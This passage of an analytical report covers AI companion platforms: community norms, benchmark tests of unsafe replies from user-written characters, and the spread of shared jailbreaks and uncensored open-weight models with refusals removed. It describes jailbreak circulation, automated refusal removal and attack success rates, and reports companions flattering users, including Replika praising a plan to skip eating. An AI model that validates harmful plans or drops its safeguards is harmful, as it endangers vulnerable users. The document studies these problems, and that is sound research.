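The rules also didn't prevent members from sharing ways around a company's limits on emotional attachment. Pataranutaporn and colleagues saw this as part of a wider habit of helping each other with technical problems. Some members set their own limits. One of Lee and colleagues' interviewees wouldn't jailbreak a companion because it would be "like trying to hack it". She was concerned about the companion's dignity, which rarely comes up in arguments about guardrails.

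The community's influence also has limits. Lee and colleagues' survey respondents ranked the community fourth among five influences on their relationships, behind themselves, the companion and the AI company, and ahead of friends and family. A separate collection of Reddit posts about AI romance fits that ranking. *Technically Love* (2026) classed about 26 per cent of the posts as concerning platforms' rules and enforcement, including censorship and changes to models, and 6 per cent as describing a loving relationship.

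As public interest grew, some interviewees moved to private or invitation-only groups to escape trolls. This protects members, but it also means fewer people will notice if a group's norms start to resemble those of the eating-disorder networks.

### Banning people with delusions, and warning everyone else

Moderators of r/accelerate, a forum for people who want AI to advance quickly, faced a more alarming version of the sentience problem in spring 2025. They announced that they had quietly banned over 100 people who believed they had made an incredible discovery, created a god or become one. 404 Media's *Pro-AI Subreddit Bans 'Uptick' of Users Who Suffer from AI Delusions* quotes a moderator who blamed the models, calling them "ego-reinforcing glazing-machines" that feed unstable personalities. ("Glazing" is slang for flattery.)

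The moderators deserve credit for saying this publicly about a technology they were enthusiastic about. The ban mostly helped everyone else, by keeping the forum readable, sparing other members from being drawn in, and keeping the movement from looking ridiculous. The banned people lost an audience, which may have been good for some of them, but someone who is quietly banned doesn't learn from it that a chatbot has been flattering them. As volunteers, the moderators could only decide who stayed. They couldn't treat psychosis, or reliably tell it from bad philosophy after reading a few posts.

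A guide can reach people earlier. *Sukino's Findings*, an index of role-play resources updated in January 2026, has a warning near the top, before any instructions for setting up a model. Sukino tells readers to be careful about using models for therapy or emotional support, especially when their mental health is poor. Sukino calls the models obedient "yes, and?" machines, after the rule in improvised theatre that actors accept whatever their partners invent, and says they can't disagree with anyone for very long and will end up repeating whatever validates the user's habits and views. Sukino also warns readers not to trust a model's judgement even if it writes well.

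This norm easily passes the test, because a lonely reader who ignored the advice would be the one to suffer, and nobody outside would hear of it. Sukino also has no general objection to risk, since the guide recommends only uncensored front ends and helps readers get around models' restrictions. Sukino thinks adults may write any story they like but shouldn't mistake the narrator for a counsellor. This position is coherent, and more useful to this audience than a lecture from a company they already distrust. It is unknown whether readers follow the advice, and someone in a bad state late at night is unlikely to reread the introduction.

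In the guide, Sukino also asks readers not to abuse free model services or open extra accounts to get around their limits, "or we might lose access to them", and not to harass providers who stop offering a model for free. Providers benefit too, but the reason Sukino gives is to protect the community's own access to models.

### Labels instead of bans

Graphika found that character creators had taken many of their tagging habits from fan fiction, including a general tag for disturbing content. The fullest version of that system is on Archive of Our Own, or AO3, a non-profit site that fans built for themselves. *An Archive of Their Own* (Fiesler, Morrison and Bruckman, 2016) studies the site as a case of a community designing a platform around its own values. According to AO3's *Terms of Service FAQ*, the site began partly because commercial sites kept welcoming fan works and later removing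 them. FIRE, an American free-speech group, cites FanFiction.Net's purges of adult stories and Wattpad's removal of LGBT ones.

AO3 accepts almost any legal fan work, however offensive, provided the writer labels it. AO3's *Spotlight on Policy & Abuse* (2025), a series of posts by the volunteers who enforce its terms, explains the labelling rules. Each work needs a rating, which can be "Not Rated". Writers must also warn of graphic violence, the death of a major character, rape, and sex involving under-18s, or else use a blanket label that means, in effect, "read at your own risk".

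Nobody at AO3 checks a work before it is posted. If a reader reports a missing warning, a volunteer reads the relevant passage and accepts the writer's judgement in a borderline case. In a clear case, the volunteer asks the writer to add a label, and adds the blanket label if the writer doesn't. AO3 never deletes a work for a missing warning. It keeps its list of warnings to four because a small team can enforce four consistently.

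Writers can add any other tags they like, from "slow burn" to "blood drinking". Volunteers called tag wranglers try to standardise these tags, according to *Trigger Warnings* (2022), a study that trained software to detect violence in these stories. Readers can then exclude what they don't want to see. Warnings also protect writers by making angry comments from upset readers less likely, according to *Feedback Exchange and Online Affinity* (2022), a study of how fan-fiction writers get reviews.

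AO3's rule on fictional minors is much closer to the permissive side of the argument among character creators. In a June 2025 post, AO3 explains that it allows sexual stories and drawings involving characters under 18 if they are labelled correctly, because United States law generally permits such fiction. It bans photorealistic sexual images of children. More than 15 per cent of the complaints it receives each year are about content that offends someone but breaks no rule. AO3 also forbids works that advocate harm to a real person or reveal private information about one, which gives outsiders some protection.

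Content labels work less well on a character platform than on AO3. An AO3 volunteer can open a story, find the scene and decide whether the label fits. A character card contains only the beginning of a story, and the model writes the rest differently for each user. A card with no violent words can still lead to a violent chat. A moderator could check the card but not the thousands of chats it will produce. A chatbot's creator can say little more than that a chat "may contain" certain content, which is also what AO3's warnings mean.

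Labels also help readers avoid a subject, but the same tags help others find it. Graphika could count thousands of personas of sexualised minors on Chub AI because their creators had labelled them. Relying on labels may be acceptable for short stories, but it works badly for an eating-disorder coach, because the users the coach endangers most are the ones looking for it.

Such a coach also talks directly to the user about meals she will or won't eat that day. A novel about anorexia can upset a reader, but it can't reply when she writes that she is hungry. AO3's ban on advocating actual harm to a real person is meant to protect the people a story is about. A character platform that borrowed this rule along with the tags would have to extend it to the user.

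## How safe user-written characters are on character platforms

A label on a character's card describes what the creator wrote, but users' safety depends on what the character says in reply. Researchers can measure this by sending the same harmful requests to many characters and counting the harmful answers. Guardrails are weaker in settings where the same requests get harmful answers more often. No model refuses everything it should, so a figure for one platform means little without another to compare it with.

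At least three things can weaken a guardrail on a character platform.

| Cause | What happens | How to isolate it |
|---|---|---|
| The platform's model | The company picks a permissive model, or trains one to be less restricted | Run the same card on two models |
| The persona text | The card describes someone who would give a harmful answer | Run the same model with and without the card |
| The conversation | Earlier messages make a harmful reply more likely | Ask the same question early and late in a chat |

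### Sixteen platforms and 5,000 questions

Wei and colleagues ran the first large test of character platforms. On each of 16 popular sites, they chose 100 of the most popular characters and 100 random others from the site's default listing, 3,200 in all. They included roughly equal numbers of male and female characters because most of the sites ask new users which gender they want to see.

The questions came from SALAD-Bench, a collection of harmful requests in 16 categories, such as fraud, toxic content and privacy. The researchers used 5,000 of its harder questions and added no jailbreaks of their own. They shuffled the questions into 100 lists of 50 and gave each popular character one list. They then reshuffled the questions and did the same with the random characters, so each group covered the full set once.

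The researchers asked each question twice in a row in a new chat and judged the two answers together, because some sites cut replies short and some characters open with a fixed line whatever the user says. MD-Judge, a model that comes with SALAD-Bench, rated each pair of answers from 1 to 5, and a rating of 3 or more counted as unsafe.

A character's score is the number of unsafe answers divided by 50, so Amos Pell, the lighthouse keeper, would score 0.40 if he gave 20 unsafe answers. For characters allowed to produce adult content, unsafe answers to the adult-content questions didn't count.

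Fifty questions give only a rough idea of one character. If Amos's true rate were 40 per cent, chance could easily put his score anywhere from 26 to 54 per cent. A platform's score is based on 10,000 questions, so chance moves it by only about one percentage point.

### What the platforms answered

On average, the platforms gave unsafe answers to 65.1 per cent of the questions, compared with 17.7 per cent for ten general-purpose models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The platforms' rates of unsafe answers ranged from just under 39 per cent for LoveScape to about 80 per cent for Joyland, while every general-purpose model was below 25 per cent. Character.AI had the third-lowest rate of the 16 platforms.

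The platforms did worst on security threats, manipulation and illegal activities, where the median rate of unsafe answers was around 80 per cent. They differed most from general models on unfair portrayals of groups and false beliefs, where general models gave almost no unsafe answers but the median platform's rate was about 60 per cent. Neither subject has much to do with romance or adventure, so it is hard to explain these answers as a side effect of making stories livelier.

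Characters that weren't supposed to produce adult content failed 46 per cent of the adult-content questions on average. Users who turn on a site's adult-content filter, for themselves or for a child, get much less protection than the setting implies.

Errors by the automated judge don't explain the gap. The researchers labelled 500 answers themselves, and MD-Judge's labels matched theirs on 85 per cent. Its errors in both directions nearly cancelled out, so it overcounted unsafe answers by roughly 4 for every 100 answers judged.

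The researchers' figures on refusals are less reliable. Refusals made up a smaller share of safe answers on most platforms than they did for most general models, which the researchers read as a sign that the platforms lack a mechanism for refusing. But they detected refusals mainly by searching for stock phrases such as "I cannot" and "As an AI". That search would miss a refusal in a character's own words, such as Amos telling a would-be fraudster to get off his rock.

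### Is it the model or the card?

The general models answered without a card, so the 47-point gap combines the effect of the platforms' models with the effect of playing a character. The course of a conversation contributes little to the gap, because each question started a new chat. Researchers could separate the two effects by running the platforms' cards on GPT-4o, or by asking a nearly blank character on each platform the same questions.

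Later work shows that the choice of model alone can make a very large difference to safety. *CompanionSafe* (Liao, Li and colleagues, 2026) gave ten models the same 1,300 combinations of companion, user and situation. GPT-5.6 Luna behaved unsafely in 5 per cent of seven-turn conversations, and Qwen3-32B in 58 per cent. Both closed and open-weight models ranged from fairly safe to very unsafe. Replacing its model could therefore make a platform much safer or much less safe, even if nobody edited a card.

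Many platforms give their models extra training for role-play, which can make the models less safe with some characters and scenarios, according to the review of earlier research in *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026).

The most direct evidence on the effect of character cards comes from *Persistent Personas?* (Luz de Araujo, Hedderich and colleagues, 2025), which tested seven models with and without a fictional character. At the start of a conversation, the models were more likely to comply with harmful requests when playing a character. They were also more likely to refuse harmless ones, so a persona can make a model worse at telling the two apart.

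Wei and colleagues' data show that safety also depends on the character. On all 16 sites, characters' scores differed by more than chance would explain. The researchers had another model label each character's traits from its public profile, then compared the character's score with its platform's average.

| Kind of character | Difference from the platform's average, in percentage points |
|---|---|
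| Villain, criminal, sex worker or maker of adult content | More than +15 |
| Cruel, vain or corrupt | About +13 |
| The user's enemy | +8 |
| The user's friend | −4 |
| Child | −10 |
| Humble, optimistic or diplomatic | About −10 |

A character's race and the story's location made almost no difference. The traits overlap, since villains are often cruel, so the figures can't be added together. The figures also don't prove that the word "cruel" causes unsafe answers, though that would fit the evidence that a short description can shift a model's replies on unrelated subjects.

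The rate of unsafe answers is about 23 percentage points higher for cruel characters than for humble ones. A humble character on an average platform would still give unsafe answers to around 55 per cent of the questions, three times the general models' rate. Most of the gap between the platforms and the general models must therefore come from the platforms' models, or from the effect of playing any character at all, rather than from nasty characters.

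### Popular characters were less safe

Popular characters had higher unsafe scores than randomly chosen ones on 13 of the 16 platforms. The difference was statistically significant on eight, including Character.AI and JanitorAI, and was as large as 10 points. Kieserman and colleagues similarly found that popular characters on Character.AI were more often violent or obsessive.

Wei and colleagues worry that platforms have little reason to make characters safer if this would make them less appealing. That is plausible, but the benchmark doesn't show that users come for the unsafe answers. Someone may love a mafia boss character for his jealousy and never ask him how to commit fraud. A platform could block the fraud advice and keep the jealousy, and most users who like him might not notice.

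The researchers also tried to predict which characters would be unsafe from their popularity, adult-content setting and labelled traits. Their best classifier had an F1 score of 0.81. This measure combines *precision*, the share of flagged characters that really are unsafe, with *recall*, the share of unsafe characters that get flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

A perfect classifier scores 1, and low precision or low recall lowers the score. If both were 0.81, the classifier would catch 81 of every 100 unsafe characters, and 19 of every 100 characters it flagged would actually be safe.

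The task was easier than the one a platform would face. The researchers labeled characters "unsafe" if they scored at least one standard deviation above the average and "safe" if they scored below it. They left out those in between, which a real site would also have to classify. "Safe" is also relative, since a below-average character could still answer half the harmful questions. Predictions for single categories were weaker, with best scores ranging from 0.56 for defamation to 0.75 for security threats.

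Wei and colleagues suggest using such predictions for specific warnings, search filters and feedback to creators while they write. Feedback seems the most promising, because many creators probably don't know that making a character manipulative may also make it more likely to give advice on committing crimes. They could then decide whether to keep the trait despite that risk.

### What happens in real chats

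The 65.1 per cent figure is the rate at which characters fail when someone asks for something harmful. People rarely start a chat with such a request, so the figure doesn't mean that two thirds of ordinary replies are harmful.

In *Beyond Her*, Deng, Xie and colleagues (2026) give a better idea of ordinary use. They built a site modelled on Character.AI, where GPT-4.1 played characters based on 500 popular ones. For a week, 102 adults in Australia who had used AI companions before chatted there for about ten minutes a day. OpenAI's moderation software screened all 17,305 exchanges, and two of the researchers checked those it flagged. About 17 per cent were flagged, nearly all for violence or harassment, and only 0.4 per cent for self-harm.

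Many of the flagged exchanges look harmless. In one, a participant described cutting up an enemy in a fantasy battle, and the anime villain Sukuna cheered them on. In another, flagged as harassment, the participant and Spider-Man's Miles Morales complained about "fat cats". Participants with low levels of depression, loneliness and anxiety had the most flagged exchanges, at 24 per cent, compared with 6 to 11 per cent in the more distressed groups. Flags would therefore be a poor way for a platform to identify users who need help.

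Problems that are rarely flagged can matter more than those flagged often. One participant from the most distressed group asked a chatbot playing Walter White, the drug maker from *Breaking Bad*, whether he would rather die or go to prison. The chatbot chose death and explained why. The answer was faithful to the show, but the chatbot had no reliable way to tell whether the participant was asking about the plot or about their own life.

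### Do guardrails wear down during a conversation?

Deng and colleagues report that flagged exchanges began, on average, 13 to 46 per cent of the way through a day's chat and ended well into the second half. They suggest that risk emerges after a relationship has built up. But flags scattered at random would produce much the same pattern. If a session had two random flags, the first would fall a third of the way through on average and the second two thirds. The data therefore don't show guardrails weakening during a day's chat, and over the week the share of exchanges flagged for harassment fell from 8.0 to 3.8 per cent and for violence from 11.6 to 8.8 per cent.

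Liao and colleagues tested the question under pressure. They gave one model the part of the user and told it to push for a particular kind of harmful behaviour, such as manipulation or encouragement of self-harm. The model playing the companion saw only its card and the chat. Averaged over ten models, the share of unsafe conversations rose with length:

| Turns in the conversation | Conversations with unsafe behaviour |
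|---|---|
| 1 | 9.8% |
| 3 | 19.7% |
| 5 | 25.1% |
| 7 | 28.1% |

The first failure came after the first reply in 84 per cent of the unsafe seven-turn conversations, so a test with single questions would have missed most of them.

A longer conversation has more replies that can go wrong, so the rise doesn't show that each reply is riskier than the one before. The published shares imply that about 5 per cent of the seven-turn conversations failed at the first reply, 11 per cent at the second or third, 8 per cent at the fourth or fifth, and 4 per cent at the sixth or seventh. The risk per reply therefore grew briefly and then fell, perhaps partly because the weaker models had already failed. The simulated users also seem to have started more gently when they had more turns, since the first reply failed about twice as often in the one-turn test.

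A long conversation can make a character safer when the user isn't pushing it toward harmful content. Luz de Araujo and colleagues prepared dialogues of more than 100 rounds with eight fictional characters, in which the user either interviewed the character or asked for ordinary help, such as a recipe. They cut each dialogue at ten points and added test questions, some harmful and some that only sounded harmful. The longer the dialogue, the more often the models refused the harmful questions. At the start, Gemma 3, playing the vampire Lestat, gave in to a request about hurting someone, but after 102 rounds it flatly refused the same request.

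The models gradually lost the characters' style and knowledge and drifted back towards how they behaved without a card, even though the card was still in the input. In the interview dialogues, they also refused harmless questions more often over time. A user would experience this drift as both better safety and worse acting.

These results are compatible, because the length of a chat probably matters less than its content. A hundred rounds about recipes move the model towards acting like an ordinary assistant, while a user who keeps pushing for cruelty gives it cruel text to continue.

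### Harm from gentle characters

Companions can harm people by agreeing with them, and a list of criminal requests is a poor test for that harm. Juneja and Lomidze (2026), in *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations*, had a model play nine users with problems such as depression, an eating disorder or post-traumatic stress. A clinical psychologist reviewed the profiles. Each simulated user first got to know the companion over 40 exchanges, then raised difficult subjects in scenes of up to 15 turns.

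On the companion app Replika, 15.2 per cent of replies were harmful. On Character.AI, 35.7 per cent were, even though the researchers avoided characters with names like "Toxic Girlfriend" and chose a neutral boyfriend and a neutral girlfriend. Two characters are a weak basis for judging the whole site, but the result shows that a card can produce harmful replies without containing a cruel line.

Most of the harm came from replies that supported the user or echoed their feelings, which made up about 91 per cent of Replika's replies. Such replies are pleasant when someone describes their daughter's hobbies, but when a simulated user announced a plan to do something dangerous, 72 per cent of them were harmful. One user with an eating disorder said she would eat nothing the next day, and Replika praised her self-awareness and promised its support. It told another, who was withdrawing from other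 people, "You don't need anyone else."

Automated judges may miss this kind of harm. *AICompanionBench* (Ren and Ebrahimi, 2026) tested 20 models as judges on 2,123 real Replika conversations that users had posted on Reddit. The models could be effective at spotting explicit harm but were weaker at spotting implicit harm. Liao and colleagues found a similar weakness in existing safety filters. Two of the three they tested scored zero at identifying companions that were controlling, manipulative, unfaithful or dismissive, even when those categories were spelled out.

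Seven or 15 turns are also very few compared with months of daily use. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Term Simulation Exposes Cognitive-Developmental Risks in AI Companions*, simulated long relationships between companions and young users. Their estimate of the risk settled only after 140 turns, and short tests underestimated it. *Long-term Measurements* (2026) points out, however, that simulated users struggle to change as a person's life changes and are unlikely to reveal kinds of harm that don't already appear in the models' training data.

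### Playing a villain well without doing harm

Wei and colleagues don't want platforms to remove every unsafe character. They write that a world of inoffensive characters "would lack depth", and they want users to know what they may get when they choose a character. They worry about a fictional criminal giving advice that would work in a real crime.

Current models are often bad at playing villains. *Too Good to be Bad* (2025) attributes this to safety training, which discourages the deceit and cruelty these roles require. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (Jun, Choi and colleagues, 2026) tested five open-weight models with 211 characters, about half of them immoral. The models improvised stories with three characters at a time, and GPT-4o scored the results. On all five models, stories with mostly immoral characters scored lower than the others, by 5.9 to 9.2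 points. With DeepSeek-V3.2, they averaged 35.6 points, compared with 44.8 for the others.

Safety differed little between famous and newly invented characters, or between cards written as structured forms and cards written as prose. However, all the cards in the test were long and detailed, and format might matter more in shorter, less detailed ones.

To see where the problem arises, the researchers compared the same model before and after it was trained on people's preferences between answers. Immoral characters scored 4.5 points lower than moral ones before this training and 7.6 points lower after it. The score for faithfulness to the card rose slightly for moral characters, from 15.9 to 16.7, but fell from 13.4 to 7.0 for immoral ones. This is good evidence that preference training worsens the problem, as users suspected when their villains refused to kill, although it comes from a single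 family of models.

Jun and colleagues then tried a method that gives the immoral parts of a card more weight while the model writes. On the two models they tested, immoral characters' faithfulness scores rose from 6.4 to 14.4 and from 15.8 to 24.4. A separate safety model flagged 0.7 per cent of the immoral characters' lines on one model and 0.5 per cent on the other. Both rates are low but more than double what they were before.

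So a model can play a much more convincing villain while saying very little that a safety filter flags. But the characters in these stories talked only to each other, and nobody asked them for help with a crime. The same villain might do badly on Wei and colleagues' questions, and Jun and colleagues acknowledge that a malicious user could exploit a more faithful villain.

A fair test would give the same character both kinds of request. A villain, for example, should threaten the hero when the story calls for it but refuse to explain how to empty a real bank account. A refusal needn't spoil the story. On Deng and colleagues' site, characters usually stayed in role when they turned down explicit sexual requests, using a joke or a firm reply, although some participants' moods dropped afterwards.

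## Shared jailbreaks and models with their refusals removed

Some users want a model that doesn't refuse, and a villain who stays in character while refusing to help with a real crime won't satisfy them. They can paste in a jailbreak that somebody else wrote, or run an open-weight model that somebody else has altered to remove its refusals. Either way, one person's work can reach thousands of strangers, but an altered model usually keeps working much longer than a jailbreak.

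A jailbreak for a closed model is useful only with access to that model, which stays on the developer's computers. If the developer retrains the model or adds a filter, every shared copy of the jailbreak can stop working at once. An uncensored model is a complete file that anyone can keep, and it will run the same way whatever its original developer or the person who altered it does later.

### How long jailbreaks circulated

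Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Do Anything Now*, collected 15,140 prompts shared between December 2022 and December 2023 from Reddit, Discord, prompt-sharing websites and two public datasets. Of these, 1,405 (about 9 per cent) were jailbreaks. They came from 803 accounts, of which 632 shared a jailbreak only once, while 28 kept revising and posting jailbreaks for more than 100 days. The busiest account posted 36 jailbreaks on three Discord servers over about eight months.

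Shen and colleagues also count 131 jailbreak "communities", which are clusters of similarly worded texts posted by people who may never have met. Nine in ten clusters were small, averaging two accounts and 42 days between the first and last posting. The larger clusters averaged 24 accounts and 208 days. The cluster around the original DAN persona lasted from January to October 2023, and they suggest that OpenAI's repeated fixes may have ended it.

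These figures measure how long people kept posting a jailbreak, which may differ from how long it worked. People who haven't tried a jailbreak can share it for months after it stops working, and people who use one that still works may stop posting it to protect it. Sharing a jailbreak widely probably shortens the time it works, since the developer might notice it. Some Discord members asked others not to repost jailbreaks in public for this reason, and one cluster took 142 days to get from Discord to Reddit.

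Jailbreaks can still succeed. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025) write in *International AI Safety Report* that skilled attackers get past safeguards within ten tries about half the time. This figure comes from developers' own tests of models released up to July 2025. The tests measured prompt injection, a related kind of attack, and the success rate had been falling slightly. In May 2026, WYSU's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), an NPR report, still described popular chatbots as open to this kind of manipulation. But jailbreak writers have to keep starting again, and a company can also act against the places where they meet, as Reddit did when it closed a jailbreak forum.

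### Why people write them

For *Summon a Demon and Bind It* (2023), Inie, Stray and Derczynski interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, within weeks of ChatGPT's release. They started with the most active participants in online discussions of jailbreaking and asked each one to suggest others. The interviewees included professors, software engineers, an artist and someone who did the inventory at a cannabis farm.

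Most interviewees did it out of curiosity and for fun. Some were also worried about the harm models might do, and shared what they found to inform developers and the public. Inie and colleagues describe the activity as non-malicious and collaborative, with people building on each other's discoveries. That probably describes their interviewees well, but the sample probably leaves out fraudsters, who would have little reason to spend an hour on a video call with university researchers. The interviews also took place when the practice was new, and curiosity may explain less of it now.

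Other people write or look for jailbreaks as a protest, like the Character.AI users who found the site's filters too strict. They want one rule removed and may not want the model to break any others.

*Uncensored AI sold on hacking forum* (Markovic, 2026) describes a subscription service for an uncensored chatbot, which the security company Sophos found in August 2026. Its seller advertised it as an alternative to jailbreaking ChatGPT or Claude, for $35 to $75 a month on the forum and less on the service's own website. A seller who relies on a jailbreak loses income when the developer fixes the weakness, while the seller of an uncensored model controls the product and can keep it working. The seller claimed the model was proprietary, but Sophos suspects, with low confidence, that it is a version of Qwen, the open-weight family from the Chinese company Alibaba.

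### Who makes uncensored models and who copies them

*Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), by the AI security company 10a Labs, is the most detailed account of this supply. The company searched the model-sharing site Hugging Face for uploads between January 2024 and early March 2026. It found 3,471 original uncensored models, 8,164 copies shrunk to run on ordinary computers, 547 blends of several models, and 178 datasets for removing safeguards.

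Copying and altering other people's models is normal on Hugging Face. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced family trees among 1.86 million models there. One IBM model had 146 descendants across five generations. A person who compresses an uncensored model is often providing the same service they provide for any other model.

This helps to explain why the people who make these models and the people who copy them are mostly different. 10a Labs counted at least 1,055 producers, who remove the refusals, and at least 1,011 redistributors, who repackage the results. Only 24 per cent of producers also redistribute. 10a Labs saw no sign that the two groups coordinate, and redistributors don't need to because the producers' models are public.

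Production of uncensored models is scattered, with about 61 per cent of producers publishing just one. Redistribution is much more concentrated, and three accounts made 52 per cent of the compressed copies. The largest account made 2,905 copies and takes requests from the public. The second made 936 and the third made 364. The owner of the third account identifies with the team behind the first, so the three accounts may belong to only two groups.

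Producers made about 89 original models a month until November 2025, when a free tool began to automate work that had required expertise. Over the next four and a half months, they made about 338 a month. The tool accounted for just over half of the new models. People may have made the rest, roughly 155 a month, in other ways, so the tool might not explain all of the growth. WYSU reports that Hugging Face listed over 6,000 models of one uncensored type in May 2026, up from about 600 in 2024, although the listing probably includes many copies.

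### Why the copies survive

Suppose someone removes a model's refusals and posts the result on Hugging Face. A second person compresses it and posts the smaller version from another account. A third adds that version to Ollama, a service that lets people install a model with one command. A few hundred people then download it to their own computers.

If Hugging Face deletes the original, its page and description disappear and nobody can download the file from there. The compressed version still works because it contains its own full set of parameters. Hugging Face could find and delete that copy too, but it can't delete copies hosted on Ollama, and neither company can delete files from people's own computers. Anyone who still has the file can upload it again under a new name.

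People repackaged each original 2.4 times on average, but the copies are unevenly distributed. One producer's 192 models account for about 1,800 of the copies, more than nine each. Without that producer, the average falls to about 1.9. Many obscure models may have no copies at all, so deleting the original could remove the model from public view.

A partial test came when the second-largest redistributor's profile and models disappeared from Hugging Face, after 10a Labs had collected its data. The researchers write that the 936 models persist as downstream copies, but they don't say how many they found elsewhere. *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, a 2025 study of uncensored models and cybercrime by Lin, Li and colleagues, provides better evidence. They found that 33 per cent of the uncensored models they identified on Hugging Face had also spread to at least one of five other hosting platforms.

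Hugging Face could still make these models harder to get. Closing the three busiest redistributing accounts would remove about half of the compressed copies in the sample, while closing three ordinary producers' accounts would barely change anything. Sokhansanj (2025), in *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, also found that five accounts supplied 60.6 per cent of the downloads he could track. But much of the conversion work is automatic, so others could take it over, and people who already had the files would keep them. Closing accounts would mostly stop casual users, who may be the least dangerous.

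### Three different counts

These three studies disagree about how many uncensored models there are, partly because they define them differently.

| Study | Models found | How the researchers found them | Main reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, to July 2025 | 11,598 | From labelled examples and the links between related models | Includes models that never had guardrails |
| Sokhansanj, to September 2025 | 8,608 | By keywords in names, tags and descriptions | The keywords included "roleplay" |
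| 10a Labs, January 2024 to March 2026 | 3,471 originals and 8,164 copies | By keywords, then an AI classifier | Nobody checked the classifier's decisions |

Lin and colleagues' list includes models that never had guardrails, which matters most when we look at popularity. The most downloaded model on the list, with almost 20 million downloads, is a basic model from the French company Mistral. Mistral released it without moderation, and people download it as raw material for all sorts of projects, so its popularity is very weak evidence of demand for models without refusals.

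Because Sokhansanj's search includes the word "roleplay", it would pick up a model that a hobbyist trained to write better dialogue, even if the hobbyist left its refusals alone. A keyword search can also miss an uncensored model if its maker gives it a name that doesn't suggest this and no description.

Lin and colleagues tested such searches on 2,436 models they had already labelled. Keyword matching classified about 74 per cent correctly, and an AI model that read the descriptions classified about 85 per cent correctly. Their own method, which also used information about what each model was made from, reached almost 99 per cent. That last figure may overstate the method's accuracy, because the labels came largely from what uploaders had written about their models, and models with clear descriptions are easier to classify.

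10a Labs used GPT-5, a stronger model than the one in that test, to sort 17,727 search results. The model made only one pass and rejected 30 per cent of the results as irrelevant. The researchers didn't compare its answers with human judgements, so its accuracy is unknown. If it were right 85 per cent of the time, it would have put about 2,700 results in the wrong category, though it may have done much better.

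The studies agree more closely on the share of copies. Compressed versions make up about 66 per cent of 10a Labs' count and 75 per cent of Lin and colleagues'. The exact totals are doubtful, but it seems safe to say that Hugging Face hosts thousands of uncensored models and that most of the uploads are copies.

### What people build with them

10a Labs also searched GitHub, a website where programmers share code, and found 1,643 applications that use or recommend an uncensored model. General chatbots were the largest group, at 37 per cent, followed by cybersecurity tools and document-processing programs at 16 per cent each. Only 92 applications were for sexual role-play or storytelling. Most of the applications are small. Together they had about 11,600 stars, GitHub's version of likes, an average of roughly seven each.

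The classifier labelled 25 per cent of the applications "explicitly malicious" and the other 75 per cent "ambiguous", with no category for harmless ones. A program that summarises a lawyer's murder files, a chatbot for a horror writer and a fraud tool whose description doesn't mention fraud could all count as ambiguous. The researchers point out that choosing a model without safeguards is deliberate, but people can have good reasons for it. The lawyer, for example, may have chosen one because other models refused to discuss stab wounds.

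The 25 per cent figure is also imprecise. The malicious category includes hacking, fraud and malware, but also content that "specifically exploits the absence of safety guardrails", which could include a story that is merely obscene. Security professionals also use attack tools to test their clients' systems, and a short description may not make clear who the intended user is.

In a study by Lin and colleagues, two security professionals spent seven days reading the code and descriptions of GitHub projects and found 229 that used uncensored models. They judged most of them benign and 14, or 6 per cent, malicious. All 14 were for sexual role-play or storytelling, not hacking. The gap between this 6 per cent and the other study's 25 per cent could reflect a real change, since the studies covered different periods. It could also reflect their different search terms, or the difference between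 two people reading carefully and a classifier that could not label anything harmless.

The same researchers looked beyond GitHub and confirmed 52 websites that ran on uncensored models. Sexual role-play was offered on 37 of them, and help with hacking or malicious code on 10. The researchers write of "hundreds of malicious applications" in their abstract, but they counted 57, made up of 43 websites and the 14 GitHub projects. Even that number depends on treating adult role-play as a cybercrime, which will seem odd to people who role-play consenting adults. Some of the material was plainly worse. Muah.AI, one of the sites, had hosted prompts for role-play about child sexual abuse, and some creators found ways to continue after it began removing them.

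Evidence of use by criminals is more limited. On three underground forums, Lin and colleagues found 32 listings that involved uncensored models. Twenty promoted applications, and in the rest experienced members helped others build their own instead of paying for a criminal service. WYSU adds anecdotes, including one about someone in a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an uncensored model to research an attack. Nobody can say how common such use is, since no company logs the use of models that people run at home.

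Hobbyist role-play seems to account for a much larger share of these models than offensive cybersecurity does. Of the 11,598 models, 3,446 had descriptions that mentioned adult role-play, while 413 mentioned offensive cybersecurity. People have also collected text from role-play forums, Chub AI and Character.AI to train such models, so a creator's work can end up in a model that the creator has never heard of.

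### How often the altered models comply

Sokhansanj tested 20 altered models and five unmodified ones on 50 unsafe requests. In the journal version of his paper, the altered models complied with 80.0 per cent of requests and the unmodified ones with 19.2 per cent. These figures replace the 74.1 and 18.8 per cent in his preprint, published a month earlier in September 2025. 10a Labs still cites the preprint's figure of 74.1 per cent.

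The difference between the two groups is far too large to be due to chance, but the 80 per cent can't be generalised to all 8,608 models, because Sokhansanj chose the 20 to cover the main model families and favoured larger and more recent releases. Lin and colleagues tested 84 uncensored models with a different set of harmful requests and got answers without a refusal 69 per cent of the time, compared with 23 per cent for 22 ordinary models. So an "uncensored" model may still refuse a fair number of requests. Neither result can be compared with the 65.1 per cent for hosted characters, because the questions were different.

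The average also combines very different kinds of request. Some of Sokhansanj's requests were for help with fraud or violence. In the category that included these, the unmodified models almost never complied, while the altered ones complied more than 75 per cent of the time. Other requests counted as unsafe only because Chinese rules restrict them, such as one for a poem praising Taiwan's sovereignty. A user in Taipei who removes that refusal is bringing the model closer to their own values, which is user-driven alignment in the wider sense. But the same alteration usually also removes the refusal to help with fraud.

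Making a model more compliant doesn't seem to make it much less capable. Only about 3 per cent of the altered models' answers were errors or nonsense. Compliance had no clear relationship with model size, and a model small enough to run on a good home computer could comply as often as one several times larger.

### The makers' reasons

Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote the tool that became popular in late 2025, gave WYSU three reasons for his work. He sees a model as a tool for finding and processing information, like a search engine, and says criminals will use it because they use every tool. He objects to a "very small set of entities" deciding what is acceptable, and says this creates a stifling intellectual climate. He fears that if only powerful people have unrestricted models, they will keep their power forever.

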